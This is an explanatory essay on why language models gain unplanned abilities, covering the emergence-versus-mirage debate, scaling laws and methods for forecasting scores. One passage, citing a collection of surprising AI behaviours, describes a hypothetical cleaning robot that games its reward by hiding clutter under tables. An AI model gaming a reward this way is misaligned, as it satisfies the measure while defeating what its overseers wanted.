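In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. It had 4,096 units and trained for a month on 82 million reviews, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in the forum post *Transfer Learning with OpenAI's Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron?*. The researchers then used its activations to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports 91.8% accuracy on a standard test, where the previous best was 90.2%, and says a single unit carried almost all the information. Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* quotes the team as being "very surprised" that predicting characters had led to the concept of sentiment.

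This discovery owed little to chance, because the researchers were studying how useful such representations are and deliberately tested them on sentiment. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) suggests that sentiment is probably a strong clue to the text of a review, but does not explain why the network kept the information in one place.

GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, drew attention for learning from examples in its prompt. Dario Amodei, who worked on it and now runs Anthropic, describes a demonstration in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). Someone gave the model five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth in English, and it translated the sixth. Nobody had designed a method for learning from a prompt. The translation was terrible, and Amodei says a word-for-word dictionary might have done nearly as well or better. Some people saw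 only a bad translator, but he and his colleagues expected the ability to improve with size. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion, and by the time its 2020 paper made learning from examples the main subject, researchers were looking for the ability.

GPT-3's ability to program surprised OpenAI. *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a February 2023 Washington Post story, is the original report. Amodei had told a conference that OpenAI found unanticipated abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After releasing the model, the company learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that developers have to release a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. He worried that someone could unknowingly build a model that was very good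 at cyberattacks.

In the later interview, Amodei said that his team had collected text from the web without making any special effort to include programs. Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the data. GPT-3 could have memorised much of the simple code it wrote, but he says it also handled new situations with code that existed nowhere on GitHub, where programmers share their work. The ability seems less mysterious given these figures, because even a small percentage of a very large corpus is a lot of Python. Anyone who had measured it would have had a good reason to test the model on programming.

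Another ability of GPT-3, chain-of-thought reasoning, went unnoticed for longer. In this kind of reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, cites Samuel Bowman's observation that people discovered this ability well after OpenAI had developed the model. In January 2022, Jason Wei and others at Google showed that large models solved many more math word problems if the prompt included a few examples worked out step by step. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and others found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" often helped even without examples. It raised a later GPT-3 version's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The sentence did not change the model's weights, so the model already had the ability before anyone found a prompt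 that brought it out.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can stay unknown until someone happens to type something that requires it. For example, the video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 with extra training for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make the model discuss any topic.

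The best-known accidental discovery is grokking, in which a network begins to succeed on new cases long after it has memorised its training examples, as the network for adding on a clock did. As people usually tell the story, a researcher at OpenAI went on holiday and left a small network training on arithmetic. The network had so far only memorised its examples, and a researcher would normally have stopped the run. After the holiday, it answered new problems correctly. The team had wanted this from the start and learned by accident how late it could happen, so the discovery was closer to pseudoserendipity.

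Nobody designed a method for any of these abilities, but they differ in other ways.

| Ability | Did developers aim at it? | Did people discover it by accident? | Did anyone predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unit | They wanted useful representations, but not a single unit | No, they were studying the network | Not the single unit |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | Yes, by the time of GPT-3 | Not in GPT-3 | Amodei's group expected it to improve with size |
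| GPT-3's programming | No | Yes, at least for JavaScript | Apparently not |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Not when they trained GPT-3 | Mostly no, researchers were trying out prompts | Apparently not |
| Grokking | They wanted correct answers to new problems | Yes | Not that it would come so late |

Nobody has shown that any of these abilities was unpredictable in principle. Training is a computation, and anyone can learn its result by running it, so an ability would be unpredictable in an interesting sense if no method that takes less computation could reveal it. Amodei made a weaker claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". Ganguli and colleagues write that such abilities cannot be predicted, but their evidence is mainly that nobody had managed to predict them.

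Forecasters also disagree, so an ability that surprises one may be expected by another. The computer scientist James Hendler told Communications of the ACM that he expected no significant surprises from later language models, which he thought would mostly become specialised systems. At about the same time, Amodei was predicting enormous gains from scale.

### Progress that people aimed at

Developers deliberately pursued much of the progress in this field. Their largest plan was to make networks bigger. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei recalls that while working on speech recognition he noticed that networks did better with more layers, more data and longer training. He thought this might be true only of speech until 2017, when he saw the results of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series.

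Researchers later expressed the pattern as scaling laws, formulas fitted to show how the loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. Ganguli and colleagues argue that these laws made model development less like trial and error and more like engineering. A company could calculate the resources needed for a given loss and invest with less risk, though it could not predict exactly which tasks the new model would be able to do.

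Developers also trained models on code deliberately, but they did so after GPT-3 had shown an unexpected ability to program. Amodei reasoned that if GPT-3 programmed so well after training on little Python, and without anyone trying to teach it, more code and computing power would greatly improve its programming. In 2021 OpenAI announced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on source code, which became the first model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Similarly, chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models such as o1 to do it unprompted.

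Developers can aim at a result without knowing how the network will achieve it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working on them, 16 of them previously undocumented. One is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Go players learn to make a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made one on the fifth line, and people thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

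The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then abandoned some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. DeepMind had built the training method to win at Go, but nobody had planned these moves.

The same freedom can produce solutions that nobody wants. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns a reward for reducing visible clutter and learns to hide things under tables. They chose the cases in their collection for being surprising, so it can't show how common such surprises are. The pattern also applies to reasoning models, whose developers choose what to reward but not the steps that earn it.

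Nobody has measured how much of the progress since 2024 was luck. Almost all of it was luck in the sense that people did not design the methods a model uses, and this includes the progress developers hoped for. Probably only a small share came from stumbling on abilities that nobody was looking for, because much of the progress seems to have come from the later stages of training, in which developers reward skills they have chosen.

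Before 2024, accidental discoveries seem to have mattered more because they gave researchers ideas about what to aim for. Even then, they may have affected only when abilities were found. Corneli and colleagues quote the philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that a discovery, unlike an invention, was "certain to happen sooner or later". So many people were trying out prompts on GPT-3 that someone would probably have asked it to write out its steps before long.

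This estimate could be too low, because a deliberate bet can also succeed by luck. Amodei recalled in 2023 that predicting the next word was such a rich objective that scaling "absolutely has to work". But he said this after scaling had worked, and in 2019 nobody had a theory that guaranteed it would. Companies also have little reason to publicise failed plans, so the successful ones may look more like foresight than they were.

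### Why predicting text produces other abilities

Some of these abilities seem far removed from predicting text. Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language that describes pictures as points, lines and shapes. According to Communications of the ACM, the model had learned only from text, but its code produced a crude unicorn.

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, argues that these unplanned abilities are by-products of learning to predict text. Predicting text accurately requires understanding what came before, and this understanding requires other skills. For example, to predict what a character in a story will say next, a network has to infer what she wants and track which events she knows about. Evolutionary selection for reproduction likewise produced animals that walk and fly. In one experiment,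 robots selected only for finding food developed a way to communicate.

Nolfi admits that the weaker the link between a skill and the training task, the less likely a network is to acquire the skill. He thinks three conditions make up for this in language models:

- The prediction error is very informative. He claims that any improvement in the system's skills lowers it and any decline raises it.
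- Written language is fairly predictable. When a robot moves through the world, small differences can grow into large ones, but a written text does not have this problem.
- Developers have an enormous amount of text to train on.

He also expects the skills to work well together, because a skill often helps prediction only in combination with others. For example, a model's factual knowledge helps it predict text only if it can also put that knowledge into words, which may be why people can access the knowledge by asking ordinary questions.

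Nolfi's article is a review and does not test this account, but other experiments provide evidence about it. If he is right, the abilities a network acquires should depend on what helps to predict its training data. The sentiment unit fits this expectation well, since its discoverers thought a network trained on books could not be expected to capture the exact sentiment of a review. The Othello network's board fits too, because knowing who holds each square helps to predict legal moves. The taxi and orbit networks fit less well, because they predicted their data accurately without an accurate street map or Newton's law. Good prediction therefore does not always require a deep understanding of what produced the data.

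Nolfi's claim about the prediction error is also too strong. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on addition, and a network raises its probability for these tokens from 0.01 to 0.8. The loss on each of them falls by ln(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only about 0.0004. Training does reinforce the new skill, but the drop in average loss is so small that a slight decline in some common skill could hide it. His account therefore explains why predicting text can lead to abilities remote from that task, but not which ones a particular network will acquire.

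Nolfi expects networks that learn only by predicting human text to be limited to the kinds of ability that people have, because those are enough to understand what people write. He contrasts them with programs that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaGo Zero, which can find strategies unknown to people. He thinks language models could still outperform any individual by combining many people's skills and by handling long texts without forgetting parts of them.

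The recent mathematical proofs do not refute this forecast. Proving theorems is a human ability even when the theorem is new, and the leading models were also trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

However, the reasoning behind the forecast has a gap, because the training objective does not stop at human skill. Text contains many things that its writers could not have predicted, such as laboratory measurements, election results and the moves of chess programs, and training rewards a network for predicting these too. Even in ordinary prose, predicting which sentence another person will write is a different task from writing one, and often a harder one. Learning to predict text could therefore reward abilities that people lack, even if understanding it requires only human abilities.

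### Automated searches for unknown abilities

Waiting for a million users to find out what a model can do is slow, and it means releasing the model first. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The search repeats four steps:

1. The scientist receives a random sample of tasks from an archive, which begins with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
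2. It writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

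With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

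Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the results. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their judgments of the answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores (F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means no false positives or false negatives). The automatic scores were slightly too generous.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to describe an object from its front, side and top views. The measurements suggest a block with a pyramid on top, though they are not entirely clear. GPT-4o described a simple pyramid 3 units high but gave its total height as 5. The missing block would explain the difference, so the answer is incomplete at best, yet Lu and colleagues present it as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

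About 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new at the end of the search, which suggests that the search had not found everything GPT-4o could do. But a new task is not always a new ability, as the 25 groups show, and the scientist decided what counted as new. The search is also limited to tasks the scientist can propose and someone can score. The automatic scores agreed with people least often on the tasks that people rated very difficult, where a developer would most need to know about an unexpected ability.

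## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

An automated search can show what an existing model can do, but developers also want to know what the next, larger model will do. They can extrapolate if test scores rise steadily with model size, but not if all the smaller models fail completely. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

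Whether these abilities appear suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone can predict them, though people often confuse the two. Water freezes suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when, and a gradual change can surprise people who were measuring the wrong thing.

### Scores that stay flat and then rise

Wei and colleagues collected published results and compared each model's score with the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Some of the results came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, one of which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On this test, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, although their training computation ranged over several powers of ten. The version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, did far better. Google's LaMDA showed the same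 pattern but improved only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights.

The results on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, look similar. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. Versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, on average, when trained with about 10²² operations or fewer. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations, 30 to 50 times as many, did much better. Few models fell in between, so these results cannot show how steep the rise was.

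Whether an ability appears also depends on more than a model's size. On 14 BIG-Bench tests, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Later research can also lower the size needed. In one study, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers got a similar benefit with an 11-billion-weight model of a different design.

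Flat scores have also led people to expect too little of larger models. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion weights, beat chance without the major changes they had suggested.

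### How the choice of score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

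chance of a correct answer = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. The chance of a perfect answer stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt has happened inside the model. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a 0.1% chance of a perfect answer on each question would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to have no ability at all.

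Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, the same outputs improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

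Schaeffer and colleagues could also create jumps on purpose. Small transformers got steadily better at recognising handwritten characters as they grew, but the ability seemed to emerge suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right. This shows that a strict score can produce a jump, but not that it produced every reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some abilities may really be emergent. They also acknowledge that a model's errors are not independent, so their formula is only an approximation.

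### Why a smooth score does not settle the matter

A jump in ability can matter even when a smoother score shows gradual improvement. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* points out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Both answers are still useless for many purposes. Wei defended the earlier reports on these grounds, saying that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Similarly, a program with one wrong token may not run. If a model goes from completing 11% of tasks to 90%, people can suddenly use it for work they previously had to do themselves, even if p has risen gradually.

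Showing afterwards that an ability improved smoothly is different from predicting it. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. Their formula can produce a forecast only if someone has already chosen a suitable partial score and measured it in small models. Small errors in forecasting p, the chance of getting each token right, also matter more as answers get longer. If a developer expects p to reach 0.99 and it reaches 0.999, the expected success rate for a 100-token answer is 37% and the actual rate is 90%.

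*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but improves continuously under a finer one. The answer depends partly on how "emergent" is defined, but whether some abilities appear abruptly even under a finer score is a factual question. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the published evidence still contains such cases.

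### Abilities that start below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence for such cases in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them repeatedly during training, and compared the scores with training loss instead of the number of weights. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained longer or larger and trained less. This suggests that a model's abilities depend on how well it predicts its training text, and that size matters because it improves those predictions.

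On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore found that improvement on these four tests began abruptly, but scores then climbed gradually. Extrapolating a straight line from the flat part would still have wrongly predicted no progress.

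They repeated the analysis of the two exams with two continuous scores. The first, the probability of the correct option, also began to improve only at about the same loss. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used in 2023 to show smooth progress on BIG-Bench. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better, but a model can lower it without learning any answers. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. Without using the question at all, a model can lower its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving each option a probability of 0.25 instead of always putting all its probability on the first option.

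Du and colleagues think this explains part of the smooth progress in the 2023 paper. They also think that only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tests that paper plotted. This depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores. For the word problems, Du and colleagues reported only whether the final answer was right, so a strict score could still explain the flat part of those two curves. A loss of 2.2 also has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and on how the program divides it into tokens.

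### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The dispute over the two exams turns on what happens to the wrong options. A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined this with five families of models and 12 multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a score:

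1. The model gives the correct option a probability out of everything it could write next.
2. The researchers divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
3. The answer counts as right if the correct option has the largest share.

The first number depends only on the correct option, whereas the other two also depend on the wrong ones. Suppose three models of increasing size complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with these invented probabilities:

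| Option | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Canberra's share | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| Model's choice | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

The probability of "Canberra" rises with each increase in model size. From the small to the medium model, it rises only because the model better predicts that an Australian city comes next. Only the large model distinguishes the capital from other Australian cities. A smooth score can therefore track progress on something other than the ability in question. Du and colleagues describe a real case in which the correct and incorrect options both became more probable during training, and their probabilities diverged only near the end.

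Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step reduces predictability. On one science test, the first number had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. The correct option's share did so for only about 40%, and right-or-wrong scores for fewer still. The Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the wrong options. Fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities do not cancel out over many questions either, since a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

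In 2023 the group recommended continuous scores as probably better for forecasting, but on these tests a continuous score was not enough. They now suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. The wrong options tend to become more probable as the correct one does, but their probabilities vary by several powers of ten, so it is unclear whether such forecasts would work.

### Many small skills

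In 2023, Eric Michaud and others proposed a model of how loss could fall smoothly even if individual abilities appear abruptly. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, predicting text consists of many separate subtasks, which Michaud's group calls quanta, and larger networks can learn more of them. If a test requires a certain combination of subtasks, a network can pass it only once it has learned them all.

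A simple version of the mathematics shows why the loss would still look smooth. Suppose a network learns its skills in order of how often text requires them, and learns each one all at once. Learning the first skill lowers the average loss by 1 unit, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9 and the k-th by 1/k². After n skills, the loss that further skills could still remove is

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + … ≈ 1/n

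The remaining loss is about 0.1 units after 10 skills, 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in skills removes about nine tenths of the remaining loss, which is the kind of regular decline that scaling laws describe. Learning the hundredth skill reduces the remaining loss by only about 1%, so nobody would notice it in the loss. But the model would go from complete failure to success on a test that depends entirely on that skill, while it would improve gradually on a test of many skills.

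Both sides could therefore be right about different abilities. Some tasks, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, are long chains of steps that a model gets steadily better at, and the jump comes from requiring every step to be right. Other tasks may depend on a skill that smaller models lack. Giving partial credit can help distinguish the two kinds of task, because scores should rise early for the first and stay flat for the second. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still treats the suddenness of these abilities as contested, which makes sense if no single explanation covers all of them.

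Schaeffer and colleagues find the idea of separate skills interesting but say it needs more study. The idea seems too simple, because even the single rule in the network that learned to add on a clock took shape gradually, well before it showed in the scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that averaging scores over easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold, even when scores on each group improve more smoothly. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump still appears with a different score, different prompts and a different group of questions, and if the larger model also works by a different internal mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A pass-or-fail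 score cannot have caused these jumps, but the measures describe a model's text in general, not its ability to do a task.

### Forecasting a score from smaller models

If small models make hidden progress on a task, a more sensitive test might reveal an ability before it appears in ordinary tests. In 2024, Charlie Snell and others tried this by fine-tuning small models, or training them a little further on examples of the task. A model that scores no better than chance with an ordinary prompt may score above chance after fine-tuning. The researchers then used the trend among fine-tuned models to estimate when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

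Other researchers fit a formula directly to test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that one formula worked well on 12 common tests for models with up to 17 billion weights:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Here C is the amount of training computation, and A and α are constants they fitted for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. Suppose a model scores 30% and α is 0.3. Since −ln 0.30 is 1.20 and 10^0.3 is about 2, ten times the computation halves 1.20 to 0.60, which corresponds to 55%. Over five models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, the formula gives 1%, 9%, 30%, 55% and 74%. A single regular law thus produces a curve that starts flat and then rises steeply. The 2023 formula for answers of several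 tokens has the same shape because it also makes the logarithm of accuracy follow a power law.

However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can forecast how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, learn more about weak models by having them read expert solutions. A test score records only success or failure, but a written solution contains hundreds of small decisions. At each token, the researchers measure how closely the model's predictions match the expert's choice (for example, whether the expert's token is among the model's top five) and how uncertain the model is. They combine 80 such measures, giving more weight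 to those that predicted scores on other tests.

They first used this method to rank 18 existing models on six difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on ordinary web text. Combining measures helped a great deal, since picking a single measure by its results on other tests gave an average correlation of only 0.54. Both approaches require scores from similar tests. In a separate experiment, they used early stages of training to forecast accuracy at later stages.

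*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the longest-range forecasts, using hints to make a test easier for the models. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on each token the weaker one writes. In the Delphi family, whose models differ mainly in scale, scores on GSM8K without hints were close to zero until about 10²² training operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

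The researchers found that a hint has much the same effect as more training. Above a minimum score, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the sum

β₁ × (logarithm of computation) + β₂ × (hint level) + β₃

where the β's are constants fitted to the small models' scores at many hint levels. To forecast a large model's score, the researchers put in its computation and set the hint level to zero. For example, if β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 6, a hint level of 0.5 adds 3 to the sum, as much as a thousandfold increase in computation. Small models with hints can therefore stand in for much larger models without them.

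| Method | What it requires | Range of forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | Smaller models that already beat chance | Up to 6.7 times the computation | Average error of 2 percentage points, but 5.6 on GSM8K |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Worked solutions and early stages of the same training run | 18 times the computation | About half the error of other methods |
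| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions, and for the best result a stronger model | 1,000 times the computation | Within 3 percentage points on GSM8K, against 13 for an ordinary formula |

The results with hints also help show whether the ability to solve these word problems appears suddenly. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones at every hint level, even when all of them scored about zero without hints. Evidently, ability was improving with size in ways the ordinary test could not detect. This favours Schaeffer and colleagues' account of GSM8K, although a model that can finish a half-written solution might still be unable to start one.

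The forecast in the table is impressive, since the large model scored 25.9%. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. But the best result relied on a teacher model that was given the solution, and solutions are hard to get for tasks that no person or model can yet do. The main comparisons also leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they are weak evidence about whether the formula predicts abilities that don't appear.

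### The limits of small experiments

All these forecasts assume that small models are informative about large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this holds even for models with 4 million weights, but only if researchers very carefully choose training settings such as the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. The relation appeared with 64 combinations but was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a careless researcher may compare a badly trained small model with a well-trained bigger one.

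Extrapolation compounds small errors even with careful tuning, and Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments mainly to decide which design works better as models grow. Task scores have been harder to extrapolate. They cite an earlier study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. They also report, in agreement with Du and colleagues, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same. Researchers can use this to infer a new model's abilities from those of an older model with equal loss, but not to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached.

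The forecasting methods also require someone to choose a task and prepare a test for it, usually with worked solutions. A developer who worries about a particular kind of cyberattack could prepare a test in advance and watch for progress in small models. OpenAI would not have prepared one for building websites, an ability it discovered in GPT-3 only after releasing the model.

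## What training loss predicts and what it leaves open

Developers can forecast training loss more reliably than most test scores, and measuring it requires only text for the network to predict, not a test of a particular task. But it is difficult to infer from a loss forecast what the model will be able to do.

### A formula for the loss

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One formula described their losses well:

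L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers fitted the other five values to their results. The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited training text, since even a perfect predictor cannot be sure which word will follow "I really like".
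- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of weights.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of training text.

Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and multiplying the amount of text by ten divides the third by about 1.9. Each row of this table has ten times the weights and ten times the text of the row above, so it takes about 100 times the computation.

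| Weights | Training tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only half as much as the one before. If a company multiplied its computation by the same factor every year and changed nothing else, the loss would fall by less each year.

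The formula's fitted values hold only for one kind of network and one collection of text, but in practice companies also change their training methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. In small models, better data made training 12 times as efficient over this period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The formula can forecast the loss of a larger model built in the same way, but not how much data and methods will improve next year.

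### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It used a simpler formula, with one term for computation and a constant for the loss that would remain however much computation was used. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI fitted the formula to much smaller models, the largest of which used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI measured on its own unpublished code, was very close to the forecast.

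OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Like Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the method works only where smaller models sometimes succeed.

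The same report describes a task on which the trend was misleading. The model had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds at the time, even if it had turned out badly. Several earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Its loss had followed the expected curve, which gave no indication that the trend on this task would reverse.

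### What OpenAI's models could do at each level of loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, again measured on the company's own code. The table gives his main figures, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave the true next token, e^(−loss). This is a geometric average, so very low probabilities lower it sharply.

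| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to have further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, writes that as training loss fell, models became capable of fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems. GPT-4 could not do original mathematical research, and the model that could gave the actual next token a typical probability only seven percentage points higher than GPT-4 did.

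A fall of 0.15 in loss per token is larger than it looks, partly because it accumulates over a long text. Over 100 tokens it adds up to 15, so the later model assigns the same 100 tokens of real code a probability e^15, or about three million, times higher. The improvement may also be concentrated in a few tokens, since much of a program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the name of a variable that has just appeared. If the whole improvement came from one token in ten, the loss on each of those tokens would fall by 1.5, enough to raise a probability from 10% to 45%.

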